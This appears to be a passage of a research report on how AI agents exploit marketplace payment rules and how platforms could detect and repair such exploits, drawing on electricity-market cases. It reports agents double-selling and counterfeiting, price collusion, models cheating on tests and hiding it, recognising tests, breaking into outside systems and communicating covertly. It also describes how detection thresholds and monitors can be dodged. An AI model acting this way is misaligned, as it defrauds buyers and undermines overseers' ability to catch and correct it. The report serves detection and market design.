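Many patches addressed the wording of an exploit but not the reason it worked. Later plans often kept the same basic method but reworded it to fit the new rules. CAISO made a similar mistake in 2000, when it banned cancelled exports only if they were non-firm. A language model working quickly wrote the patches in the simulation, so the result is weaker evidence of what an experienced market designer could achieve.

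### From written plans to live trades

All of these results depend heavily on one language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which simulated each plan's consequences and decided whether the plan matched a known fix. When the researchers checked part of its work, it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 matches, and people accepted about 90 percent of the actions it had inferred from the plans. Those checks do not establish that a plan would succeed in the real world, where an airline might notice the traveler or a regulator might interpret a rule differently.

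The retrained model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is small compared with the leading commercial systems. Four other small models rediscovered between 46 and 52 percent of the known fixes after the same training, so the behavior was not limited to one model. Liu and colleagues did not test the leading commercial systems or agents that use software tools to carry out their plans.

The model also never had to trade. It wrote a plan and got a score immediately, whereas JPMorgan's traders had to submit real bids, wait for the results and risk losing money. An agent in a live market would have to do the same, and its score would be much noisier. But it could make far more than 60 attempts, and its profits would come from the real payment formula instead of a language model's estimate.

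### Software that raises electricity prices

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated a small grid with four power plants and had a learning program choose each plant's bids. Each program received data on its own output and profit and on prices across the grid, and adjusted its bids over 100,000 rounds. When transmission capacity was limited, prices rose well above what they would have been if every plant had bid at cost.

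High prices alone do not prove tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices up without ever agreeing to do so. A full line can also give a plant market power. The researchers therefore picked three suspicious cases and ran three tests on each:

- They forced one plant to take the largest immediate profit. In two cases, rivals responded by cutting their bids, which reduced that plant's profit, and then gradually raised them again.
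- They retrained the programs with almost no memory and little weight on future profits. The punishment disappeared in those two cases, but the bids did not generally fall.
- They let each plant in turn pursue its own immediate profit. In the same two cases, the plants gained at first and then generally earned less than before.

Those two cases fit tacit collusion, though the second test suggests that market power also held prices up. The remaining case failed all three tests, so market power explains it better. The result is harder to apply to real firms because, during training, the part of the programs that evaluated their bids could use information about the whole market, which competing companies would not normally share.

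Language models can push up prices without this kind of training. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated ten households selling solar power to ten others. Sellers could always sell to the utility for 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and buyers could always buy from it for 20 cents, so any price in between made both better off. The auction set the price halfway between the last accepted bid and the last accepted offer, and the expected competitive price was 15 cents.

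OpenAI's GPT-5 mini chose each household's bids and was told to get the best result for that household over time. The price rose from about 14 to 18 cents per kWh over 100 rounds and was still climbing at the end. This increase cut a buyer's savings from 6 cents per kWh to 2 and raised a seller's gain from 4 cents to 8. The sellers' models detected that buyers kept accepting higher prices, and the buyers' models kept accepting them because the utility would have charged even more. With a simple learning program that tried different prices and favored the most profitable ones, the price settled at about 16.5 cents.

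In both simulations, buyers received the electricity they paid for, though at a high price, so neither shows an exploit like JPMorgan's or Sonoran's. The programs also had little chance to find one, because the simulated markets had no top-ups, reserves or day-ahead schedules to buy back. In the power plant simulation, each program controlled only one number, which determined how steeply its bids rose above cost.

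Agents can also fix prices by openly agreeing on them, which does not require a flaw in a market's payment rules. In a simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers settled on a price of 15 and praised one another for avoiding competition.

Software that learns to trade does not always lead to high prices. In *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets*, Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2025) trained simulated companies to invest in Italian power plants, and had to search extensively for training settings that made the companies behave competitively. Results from such models therefore depend partly on training choices unrelated to the market's rules.

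Seredyński and Tsaousoglou note that real market participants increasingly experiment with bidding strategies that learn. Batteries are an obvious use, because their best bids depend on price forecasts. A program rewarded for a battery's total income would treat a dollar of bid cost recovery the same as a dollar from selling energy. If it could choose the starting charge it reported to CAISO, it could learn by trial and error that some false reports paid well.

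### Agents buying and selling for people

The published marketplace experiments gave agents very different instructions, which affects how much each experiment can show about unprompted behavior. The gentlest experiment was Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking the employees to approve them.

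Anthropic reported no exploits, but agents had little to exploit in the market. It had no set bargaining procedure, and the company said it had not made the market especially competitive or adversarial. Stronger models got better prices. One sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in a parallel run. People with weaker agents generally did not notice they had done worse, so an owner might also fail to notice that another agent was exploiting theirs.

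*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation from Microsoft to test whether agents could be manipulated. Customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for orders. Some businesses used false awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to attract customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks, while some weaker models sent all their payments to a business that used hidden commands. The researchers wrote the tricks, so the experiment does not show agents inventing them.

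Customers' agents in the marketplace chose the first offer they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. A business's agent could learn to exploit this weakness. By answering instantly, it could beat a slower agent that had a better offer, even though the marketplace had no rule favoring speed.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave sellers a financial reason to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled both the buyers and the sellers, and buyers could see only a seller's ratings and the advertised quality. An honest seller made $4 on a high-quality product and $1 on a low-quality one, while a seller who advertised a low-quality product as high-quality made $6.

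In an average run, about 46 of 357 sales (13 percent) were counterfeit, although nobody had told the sellers to deceive anyone. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, all of them said they intended to take advantage of the end of the game, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and around 63 percent said they planned to return under a new identity. The researchers had asked about these particular weaknesses, and the sellers cheated much less often than their answers suggested.

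The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit of $8 for a product advertised as high-quality. A buyer who proved the claim false received the deposit, less a $1 fee, so the seller's $6 profit became a $2 loss. Counterfeit sales fell to 14 of about 462, or 3 percent. The deposit worked less well when the researchers told sellers about a price war, which made honest sales look less profitable.

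### Selling the same tablet twice

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on agents given ordinary instructions. The researchers simulated a second-hand marketplace with 100 agents for 30 days, then put a different model in charge of 20 agents for another week. The instructions told agents to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private.

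The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so a seller with one tablet could promise it to two buyers. The platform also recorded a deal as complete once both sides confirmed it, even if the item did not exist. All five models tested promised the same item more than once. They made 71 such attempts, and 58 of them ended in deals that the platform recorded as complete.

It is unclear how many of these attempts were deliberate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 16, but its recorded reasoning shows it considering a double promise in only six cases. It probably lost track of its stock in many of the others. For GPT-5.4, the two counts were equal, so a larger share of its attempts may have been deliberate. Even an accidental double sale defeats the purpose of recording completed deals, and it leaves the second buyer no better off than a deliberate one would.

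In another version, the researchers gave agents sales targets and deadlines but did not ask them to break any rules. Attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107. Most of that increase came from the agents making more deals, 1,921 compared with 1,457. The rate rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals.

Direct instructions to cheat had a much larger effect on some models. The share of GPT-5.4's sales that went through with a missing or misdescribed item rose from 14 to 55 percent, while GPT-5.5's share rose only from 13 to 16 percent. Across the five models, average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly because agents sold things they had never had. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results as if buyers who inspected an item had refused bad deals, almost all of that gain disappeared, leaving average earnings of $17.65 with ordinary instructions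 and $18.18 with instructions to cheat.

Longer business simulations give agents more time to develop such habits. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that the instructions on file asked agents to operate profitably but did not mention deception or collusion. *CoffeeBench* (2026) notes that researchers have seen agents collude on prices and mislead suppliers in business simulations. Both behaviors can be profitable even when a platform's rules have no flaws, so they are weaker evidence about exploits than the double promises.

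### Newer models on coding tests

Coding tests provide much more evidence about newer models than marketplaces do. Rogero (2026) reviewed that evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. He cites the independent evaluator METR, which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. The coding company Cursor examined 731 attempts by the later Claude Opus 4.8 at another test. An auditing model judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out.

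Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 METR test, a model cheated 80 percent of the time, both with the original instructions and when METR added "Please do not cheat." It cheated 95 percent of the time when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Some of this conduct goes well beyond using a badly written rule. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to find answers to the tests they were taking. A program that contains the expected answers to a test instead of computing them is a closer parallel to a market exploit.

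Events before the attack also show how a patch can fail. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had spent more than two months misusing an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, fixed the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

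Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On a test called ImpossibleBench, more capable models also generally cheated more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, more capable models cheated less. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on its main set of software tasks.

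Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Rogero cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may start when the tasks get harder. A capable model could then look honest on an easy test because it can solve the problems properly, and still cheat on a test that is too hard for it. For a trading agent, the equivalent would be a profit target it cannot meet by trading honestly.

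## How could exploits be detected in a marketplace of AI agents?

CAISO's monitors traced JPMorgan's profits using records they already had of bids, plant output and payments. A marketplace for AI agents will have similar records only if its designers choose to keep them, and checking whether a seller delivered anything may be harder. But agents can leave detailed logs, and a monitor may be able to rerun the same agent under different rules, which is impossible with a human trader.

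### How far does the comparison hold?

Companies that sell wholesale electricity in the United States have to identify themselves, and more than 3,600 of them report their transactions to FERC each quarter. A closed agent marketplace could also require account holders to identify themselves, but open systems let anyone in. One open system is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, which went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied its registries on three blockchains up to May 13 and found more than 170,000 registered agents. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file and a working service address.

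Power markets also have meters to check how much electricity was delivered. Some agent work, such as delivering a parcel, is nearly as easy to check, but a market report can arrive on time and still be worthless. ERC-8004 includes a registry where independent checkers could record whether an agent's work was sound. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry by May.

A marketplace of AI agents could have better bid records than CAISO did. If all negotiations take place on the platform, it can keep every offer and message, whereas CAISO could not see Enron's deals with partners outside California. The platform loses this advantage if agents negotiate elsewhere and use it only for payment.

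A marketplace for ordinary goods and services has no specialised regulator like FERC, although laws on fraud and consumer protection still apply. The platform can require participants by contract to provide documents and suspend anyone who refuses, which might be quicker than the almost seven months CAISO's monitor waited for JPMorgan's profit estimates. But it has no such power over a company that hasn't signed a contract with it, such as the developer of an agent's underlying model.

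Speed is a bigger difference. CAISO's day-ahead auction ran once a day, so JPMorgan had at most 198 rounds in the 198 days between its first negative bids and CAISO's request for a rule change. An agent that gets a result every minute would complete 198 rounds in three hours and 18 minutes. Feedback may not keep up with agents that fast. In the simulated shop tested by Lei and colleagues, buyers' ratings appeared only after a delay, so buyers in the first rounds had none to go by.

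If new accounts are easy to open, a banned seller can return, and checks based on one account's totals are less effective. For example, if a platform reviews accounts that collect more than $5,000 a month from a guarantee, an owner can avoid review by splitting $6,000 evenly across ten accounts.

Many agents may also run on copies of the same model, and these copies could each find the same odd bid independently. If 200 companies' agents made that bid on the same morning, a monitor might wrongly suspect that the companies had talked to each other. Monitors therefore need to know which model each agent uses. *Diagon* (2026), a test market in which agents hire one another, records this along with trades, reputations and the agents' stated reasoning.

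### Five checks

The methods used in electricity markets suggest five checks. The last column of the table shows which have been tried on agents and which are still inferences.

| Check | Data needed | Likely false alarm | Evasion | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit by source | Income from each type of payment, and costs | A necessary seller with high costs | Inflated invoices from a related company | Used in electricity; inference for agents |
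| Promise against delivery | Orders, proof of delivery, inspections | An honest mistake or a dispute over quality | Delivering only what the platform is likely to inspect | Tried in simulated marketplaces |
| Linked accounts and circular trades | Owners, sources of funds, payments between accounts | Unrelated customers of the same exchange | Separate funding and more intermediaries | Tried on live agent ratings and payments |
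| Probing | All offers, including rejected and cancelled ones | Ordinary price experiments | Splitting the tests between accounts | Inference from JPMorgan's bidding |
| Sudden spread of one strategy | Terms and time of each offer, and the model used | Honest responses to a new fee or model update | Varying details that do not affect the payment | Proposed; inference for exploits |

### A guarantee that pays too much

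The following example is invented. A platform where agents translate documents guarantees sellers' stated costs, using the same basic formula as California's top-ups. In one month, an agent completes 1,000 jobs, earns $3,000 from customers and spends $4,000 on computing and other services. It also receives $5,000 from the guarantee, so it must have stated costs of $8,000:

guarantee payment = stated cost − market income = $8,000 − $3,000 = $5,000.

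The agent lost $1,000 in the market, but the guarantee paid it $5,000, so it made $4,000 overall. A guarantee limited to its actual loss would have paid $1,000 and left it with no profit. The platform should flag this agent because all its profit came from the guarantee paying more than the agent lost.

Now suppose a second agent translates medical records and pays a specialist to check every page.

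| | First agent | Medical translator |
|---|---|---|
| Market income | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Guarantee payments | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Actual costs | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| **Profit** | **$4,000** | **$0** |

The platform can't tell these agents apart if it sees only the payments and stated costs. It could ask for receipts, but the first agent's owner might have a sister company buy the computing for $4,000 and sell it to the agent for $8,000. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), which includes a simulated market of shopping agents, advises platforms not to assume that agents report truthfully.

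A second test is to check whether the platform would still have chosen the seller if it had counted the guarantee as part of the price. The first agent won its jobs by quoting $3 each, but customers and the platform together paid $8 per job. Suppose the platform reruns the month's matching at $8 and finds that other sellers had offered to do 960 of these jobs equally well for $4.50, without a guarantee. The first agent would lose those jobs, and the overpayment was 960 × ($8.00 − $4.50) = $3,360. The medical translator would keep nearly all its jobs because nobody else offered the specialist check.

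This test can still miss a seller that uses its market power to overstate its costs when customers have no alternative. It can also flag an honest but expensive seller that the platform should not have chosen. And it leaves out any rivals that stopped bidding because they could not match the $3 price.

### Did the buyer get anything?

To catch sellers who promise one item to two buyers, as in Wang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, a platform would need to link each order to a particular item and to proof that the buyer received it. For services, it could inspect a random sample of the work. The sample has to be unpredictable, or an agent could learn to do good work only on inspected jobs.

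Ratings are a poor substitute for proof of delivery. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7 percent of the feedback on each blockchain they studied had no proof of payment or link to a specific task. During the study period, only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had sent even one digital-dollar transfer of the kind agents commonly use for payments.

The average score is also easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating can move the average to any target *t*:

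new rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m.

ERC-8004 sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, one perfect rating would lift the median agent's average to 90. Submitting a rating typically cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. The standard includes a warning against using unfiltered averages and leaves the selection of trustworthy reviewers to other services, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such service existed yet.

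### Linked accounts and circular payments

ERC-8004 stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can still rate it from another account. To detect this, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source. These made up 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. On Base, removing the flagged ratings left 86.8 percent of rated agents with no ratings.

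Funding from the same source does not prove that accounts are under shared control, because an exchange can fund many unrelated customers. But the largest groups of accounts also gave the same few scores to one agent after another and reused the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the damage without identifying every fake account, by capping the money at risk according to how much trust honest agents have extended to a group. Creating more fake accounts inside the group would not raise the cap.

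Payment records can reveal circular trades. x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets software pay for a service as part of a web request. According to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, reports put one month's x402 payments at $24 million, but only $3 million appeared on the blockchains. Lucas Shin of Artemis Analytics removed accounts that repeatedly paid themselves or passed money in a loop, which left $1.6 million.

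Artemis keeps its detailed method secret so that traders can't design around it. Four Pillars reports that Artemis flagged an average of 64 percent of x402 transactions between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day. Because the method is secret, outsiders can't check how many of the flagged payments were honest.

x402station (2026), by contrast, publishes its thresholds. It flags a service with at least 1,000 calls from no more than two payers, for example, or one with at least 20,000 calls per payer. In July 2026, it flagged 19 services, which accounted for 13.4 percent of all reported calls. A seller could stay below both of these thresholds by making 1,000 calls from three of its own accounts. x402station acknowledges that it cannot see links between accounts and that its flags are not proof.

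Payment patterns do not reliably show who is an agent. TRM Labs notes that its test could classify an honest agent as a simple script if the agent repeatedly pays one service. Bitquery found that agents' purchases, ordinary shopping and transfers to trading platforms all look the same in x402 data, so it separated them by payment size and destination. A marketplace would reduce this uncertainty if it recorded the owner, the order and the payment together.

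Checking each payment separately can miss a scheme that involves several agents. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cryptocurrency exchange with ten agents and instructed some of them to promote a new token and sell it to others. In half of the runs, an automated reviewer could allow, flag or block each trade. It checked for ten warning signs, including coordinated trading and trades that an account makes with itself, but it had access only to the trader's own recent messages.

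In one run, agents coordinated privately and promoted a token publicly, and another agent bought some. The reviewer repeatedly blocked attempts to sell but let a later request through, and the token balance changed in the same round. The records were not enough to establish that this request caused the change. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish messages or trades that fit a scheme from matching changes in the accounts, and from a loss that can be traced to the scheme. A marketplace could pause trading when messages or trades fit a scheme, which is the weakest evidence, but require a traceable loss before imposing a penalty.

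### Probing and sudden spread

Agents could probe a platform's rules much as JPMorgan's traders probed CAISO's software. An agent testing a refund rule might place 40 small orders, cancel each after a different number of minutes, and then place 5,000 orders and cancel them after the delay that paid the most. The platform has to examine the sequence of orders to detect this, because each cancellation looks ordinary by itself.

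Honest agents experiment too, especially if they learn from their results. An experiment is more suspicious if it varies something that changes the payment without changing what the buyer receives. In the invented translation market, trying different prices would be normal, but stating different costs for identical jobs would be worth investigating. An agent could avoid this check by practising offline. The model studied by Liu and colleagues found exploits using the text of the rules and a simulator's scores, without sending test orders to a real market.

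The platform could group offers by the terms that affect payment to see whether a strategy is spreading. Suppose 1 percent of sellers state exactly the maximum allowed cost on Monday and 30 percent do so on Wednesday. If they all use one model that was updated on Tuesday, the update may explain the change, rather than coordination. The platform could still be losing money either way, so it should check what it is paying these sellers before investigating whether they coordinated.

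Two recent papers propose monitoring all the agents in a market together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends requiring companies to share their monitoring data and letting a marketplace automatically suspend agents whose prices rise together. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests using separate overseer agents, with no stake in the profits, to watch both market results and messages. Both proposals mainly target collusion. The same data could reasonably be used to find agents copying an exploit, but automatic suspension could remove many honest sellers after a model update.

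### Can investigators trust an agent's log?

An agent's log can contain both its actions and its written reasoning, but the actions are much better evidence. The platform should keep its own copy of orders, messages and payments, since the agent's owner may have a reason to delete or change theirs. The written reasoning may show why the agent acted, but a lack of written reasoning proves little.

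The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to use forbidden shortcuts, although nobody had told the models to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often wrote no reasoning about the shortcut. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

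AISI found most of this behavior by having another language model read the full record of each test. AISI calls the results a lower bound because the reviewing model can miss cases. Detection may also be getting harder. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

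Logs can also make an agent's mistake look deliberate. In one test in *Propensity Inference* (2026), many models appeared to ignore evidence of wrongdoing because they had not read all the files. Similar confusion could explain some of the double promises in Wang and colleagues' marketplace. A platform can take back an undeserved payment either way, but it needs stronger evidence before accusing an owner of deliberate abuse.

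### Replaying an agent under different rules

Investigators could test an agent's motive directly by rerunning the agent with one rule changed. In the invented translation market, they would have the agent state its costs in 30 separate runs, each starting from the instructions and memory it had before a job. They would then repeat the test with the guarantee removed. If the agent doubled its stated costs in 27 of the first 30 runs but only two of the second 30, the guarantee would be the likely reason.

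Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Would This Change Your Answer?* to explain unexpected behavior by language models. For each case, an investigating agent made 5 to 15 changes to the prompt and measured how often the behavior still occurred in 30 responses to each changed prompt. The researchers also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. A predictor with access to these tools forecast the effect of a change no better than one that only read the transcript. The researchers advise checking claims about causes with further experiments where possible.

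Such experiments have already corrected some alarming interpretations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* discusses models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced the behavior to confusion rather than self-preservation, which researchers had suspected. They also found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated a test as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. *Model Incrimination* provides six simulated agent tasks for practising this kind of investigation.

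An agent that recognises a replay as a test may behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The researchers then took real conversations and had the model write only the next response. On all three of their measures, the model showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

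A trading agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it uses tools and other parties respond to it. Williams and colleagues tried replaying about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with a second model imitating the tools. They gave that model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a third model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the replay 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. When the second model lacked the additional information, the third chose the replay only 11.6 percent of the time.

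Even realistic replays can badly underestimate misconduct. In one form of reward hacking, a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues used replays to predict that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the replay and the real system. A marketplace replay would also have to predict how other agents would respond to a changed offer, so its errors could be larger.

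The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without saying so, so investigators also cannot rely on an agent to tell them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of AISI staff's work with a coding agent to separate suspicion caused by an unrealistic setting from suspicion caused by the task itself. Unrealistic tests can also exaggerate misconduct. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Gemini agents in which sabotage fell to near zero when the researchers made the setting more realistic and did less to push the agents toward misbehaving.

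These experiments did not test trading agents under altered payment rules, so this use of replay is still an inference. Replay would also require the agent's owner to preserve the exact model version, instructions, memory and tool results. Investigators should first rerun the agent under the original rules and check that it makes roughly the same offers as in the market. If it does not, the owner may have supplied a different agent, or the replay may be missing something that affected the original decision.

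## How should a marketplace of AI agents be redesigned once an exploit appears?

Replaying an agent to find out why it made an odd bid can take days, and its owner may keep profiting from the exploit in the meantime. The platform therefore has to act before it knows the motive, as CAISO did in March 2011 when it changed its payment formula during FERC's investigation of JPMorgan. A marketplace that writes its own rules could act within hours.

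### Hold the money and let trade continue

Letting an exploit run for a while shows investigators more of the pattern and avoids alerting the agent's owner. But a platform that keeps its own logs already has much of this evidence, and waiting can be expensive. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) reports that a faulty trading algorithm at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Knight's loss didn't involve an exploit, but it shows how much money software can lose before people react.

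The platform can often avoid the choice by withholding only the suspect payment. In the invented translation market, one agent spent $4,000, stated costs of $8,000 and collected $4,000 more than it had lost. If 200 sellers copy it, the platform overpays them $800,000 a month, or about $187,000 a week. Suppose another 50 honest sellers need $5,000 a month each. Withholding the guarantee for a week delays about $58,000 owed to them, which the platform can pay later with interest. If it keeps paying the guarantee instead, it may never recover the $187,000. Honest sellers with little cash could still fail while they wait, so the platform could advance them money based on costs it had checked in earlier months.

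Before changing any rule, the platform should save a copy of the market, including open orders, balances and, where owners agree, the agents' memories. Wang and colleagues saved their simulated second-hand marketplace as it stood on day 30 and ran each variant from a separate copy. Investigators could rerun suspicious agents from such a copy, and designers could test the rule change on it.

### How much to freeze

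If the exploit depends only on the guarantee, the platform can freeze the guarantee and let ordinary sales continue. If low quotes backed by the guarantee are also driving out honest rivals, the platform may have to suspend guaranteed jobs. Stopping the whole market makes sense when the platform can no longer tell which balances or deliveries are real.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers, which automatically slow or halt trading when a warning sign crosses a threshold. The mildest would raise fees or limit requests for particular fast-moving agents, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Trading would resume once the platform had identified the cause and, if necessary, contained it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market.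 A one-minute delay would hardly matter to someone buying a translation, but it would slow down a program that depends on the result of each attempt to make the next.

Circuit breakers can create new exploits. An agent that gains when its rivals miss a deadline has a reason to trigger a halt, so the platform should extend deadlines during halts.

Permanent limits reduce the damage an exploit can do. US brokers must reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds before they reach the market, and a platform could similarly limit how much each owner may claim in an hour. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) combines caps on the rate, value and volume of agents' transactions with the legal authority to pause them. A marketplace can obtain that authority through its contracts, which should state who may order a freeze, how long it may last and how a seller can appeal.

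### Recovering what the platform has paid

CAISO spent more than two years establishing that it could reverse past payments, and some of the sellers who had to repay had done nothing wrong. A platform can avoid much of this dispute by stating in advance that guarantee payments are provisional for, say, 60 days. During that time it could recover any excess regardless of intent, and it would have to prove deception only to impose a penalty. It would take back $4,000 from the overclaiming agent and nothing from the medical translator, whose costs were $8,000.

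A buyer's right to repayment is worth little if the seller has emptied its account and left. Xiong and colleagues describe two ways agents receive x402 payments. A direct payment reaches the seller's wallet immediately, while an escrow payment goes to a shared contract that holds the money and later releases it, minus fees. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) uses escrow for purchases such as travel, where delivery comes later. It makes someone accountable for confirming delivery and allows time for challenges.

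Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents post a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. The bond would have to match what a seller could collect before the next check. A $1,000 bond would not deter an owner who can overclaim $4,000 and then open a new account.

### Patch quietly, then explain

Publishing a flaw while it is still profitable encourages others to exploit it. Tomašev and colleagues propose sharing vulnerability reports only with vetted human overseers and designated monitoring systems. But buyers and honest sellers cannot protect themselves from a flaw they do not know about. Other agents may also find the flaw without a published report, since the model that Liu and colleagues trained found loopholes using only the rules and its scores.

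The best time to disclose an exploit is soon after the patch takes effect. Sellers need to know the new rule, and the people who lost money because of the flaw should be able to check the repair. If other platforms use the same formula, the announcement also reveals their flaw, so they should first get a private warning and a short deadline to fix it.

### Repairing the guarantee

A narrow patch might reject any claim of exactly $8,000, but agents would then claim $7,999. Many of the patches in Liu and colleagues' simulation failed for a similar reason, because they changed the wording and left the reward in place. Lowering the maximum claim to $6,000 would do more, but would leave the medical translator with a loss. The platform could instead replace stated costs with costs it has checked:

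top-up = verified cost − market income, whenever that difference is above zero.

The table compares the monthly results if neither seller changes its prices or spending.

| Rule | Overclaiming agent's top-up | Its profit | Medical translator's top-up | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated costs, up to $8,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Stated costs, up to $6,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
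| Verified costs | $1,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| No guarantee | $0 | −$1,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |

Paying verified costs removes the overclaiming agent's profit without hurting the medical translator. It also gives the agent a reason to quote an honest price. The agent spends $4 per job, and rivals had offered to do nearly all of its jobs for $4.50 each. If it quoted $4.20 instead of $3 and kept its 1,000 jobs, it would make $200 without drawing on the guarantee.

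But an owner who is reimbursed for its exact costs gains nothing by reducing them, since each dollar saved lowers the top-up by a dollar. The owner can also still inflate the costs by buying computing through a sister company at twice the price. The receipts are genuine, so the top-up returns to $5,000. The agent reports no profit, while the sister company makes $4,000.

### What checking costs would take

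The platform would need to know who owns each major supplier and what unrelated customers pay for the same computing. It could then reimburse the lower of the invoice and the ordinary market price. Usage records sent directly by the computing provider would show whether the agent had used what it bought. For the medical translator, the platform would also have to confirm that the specialist had checked the pages.

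PJM, the eastern US market operator, faced a similar problem in its capacity market, where owners sell a promise that their plants will be available in a later year. FERC (2021) describes a system that treated offers below a default cap as competitive and reviewed the costs behind higher ones. According to a commissioner's statement in FERC's *Docket Nos. ER24-98-000, ER24-98-001*, sellers under review had to send data and documents to PJM and its market monitor. PJM then set a maximum offer for each resource.

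The default cap saved work, but if it was set too high, many expensive offers would go unreviewed. PJM calculated the cap by multiplying a penalty rate, a balancing ratio and the number of periods in which it expected to assess plants' performance, so forecasting ten times too many periods would make the cap ten times too high. In *Docket No. EL19-47-000*, FERC ordered PJM to replace the cap because PJM's forecast of those periods was unreasonable.

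Danly (2022), in *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, objected that wider review let the monitor impose its own view of costs and risks on any offer it considered unsupported. A translation platform would face similar disputes, for example over whether a second specialist's check is a necessary cost.

The platform could accept cost claims of up to $4 per job without documents and review only higher claims. A seller that lowered its costs from $4 to $3.50 per job would keep the difference, so it would have a reason to cut costs. However, the platform would overpay sellers whose costs were already lower, and it would have to update the $4 allowance as computing got cheaper.

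### Design principles and their price

Verified costs repair one payment. The principles in the table would limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

| Principle | In the translation market | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for verified facts | Cover checked costs of translations that pass inspection | Inspections and disputes over quality |
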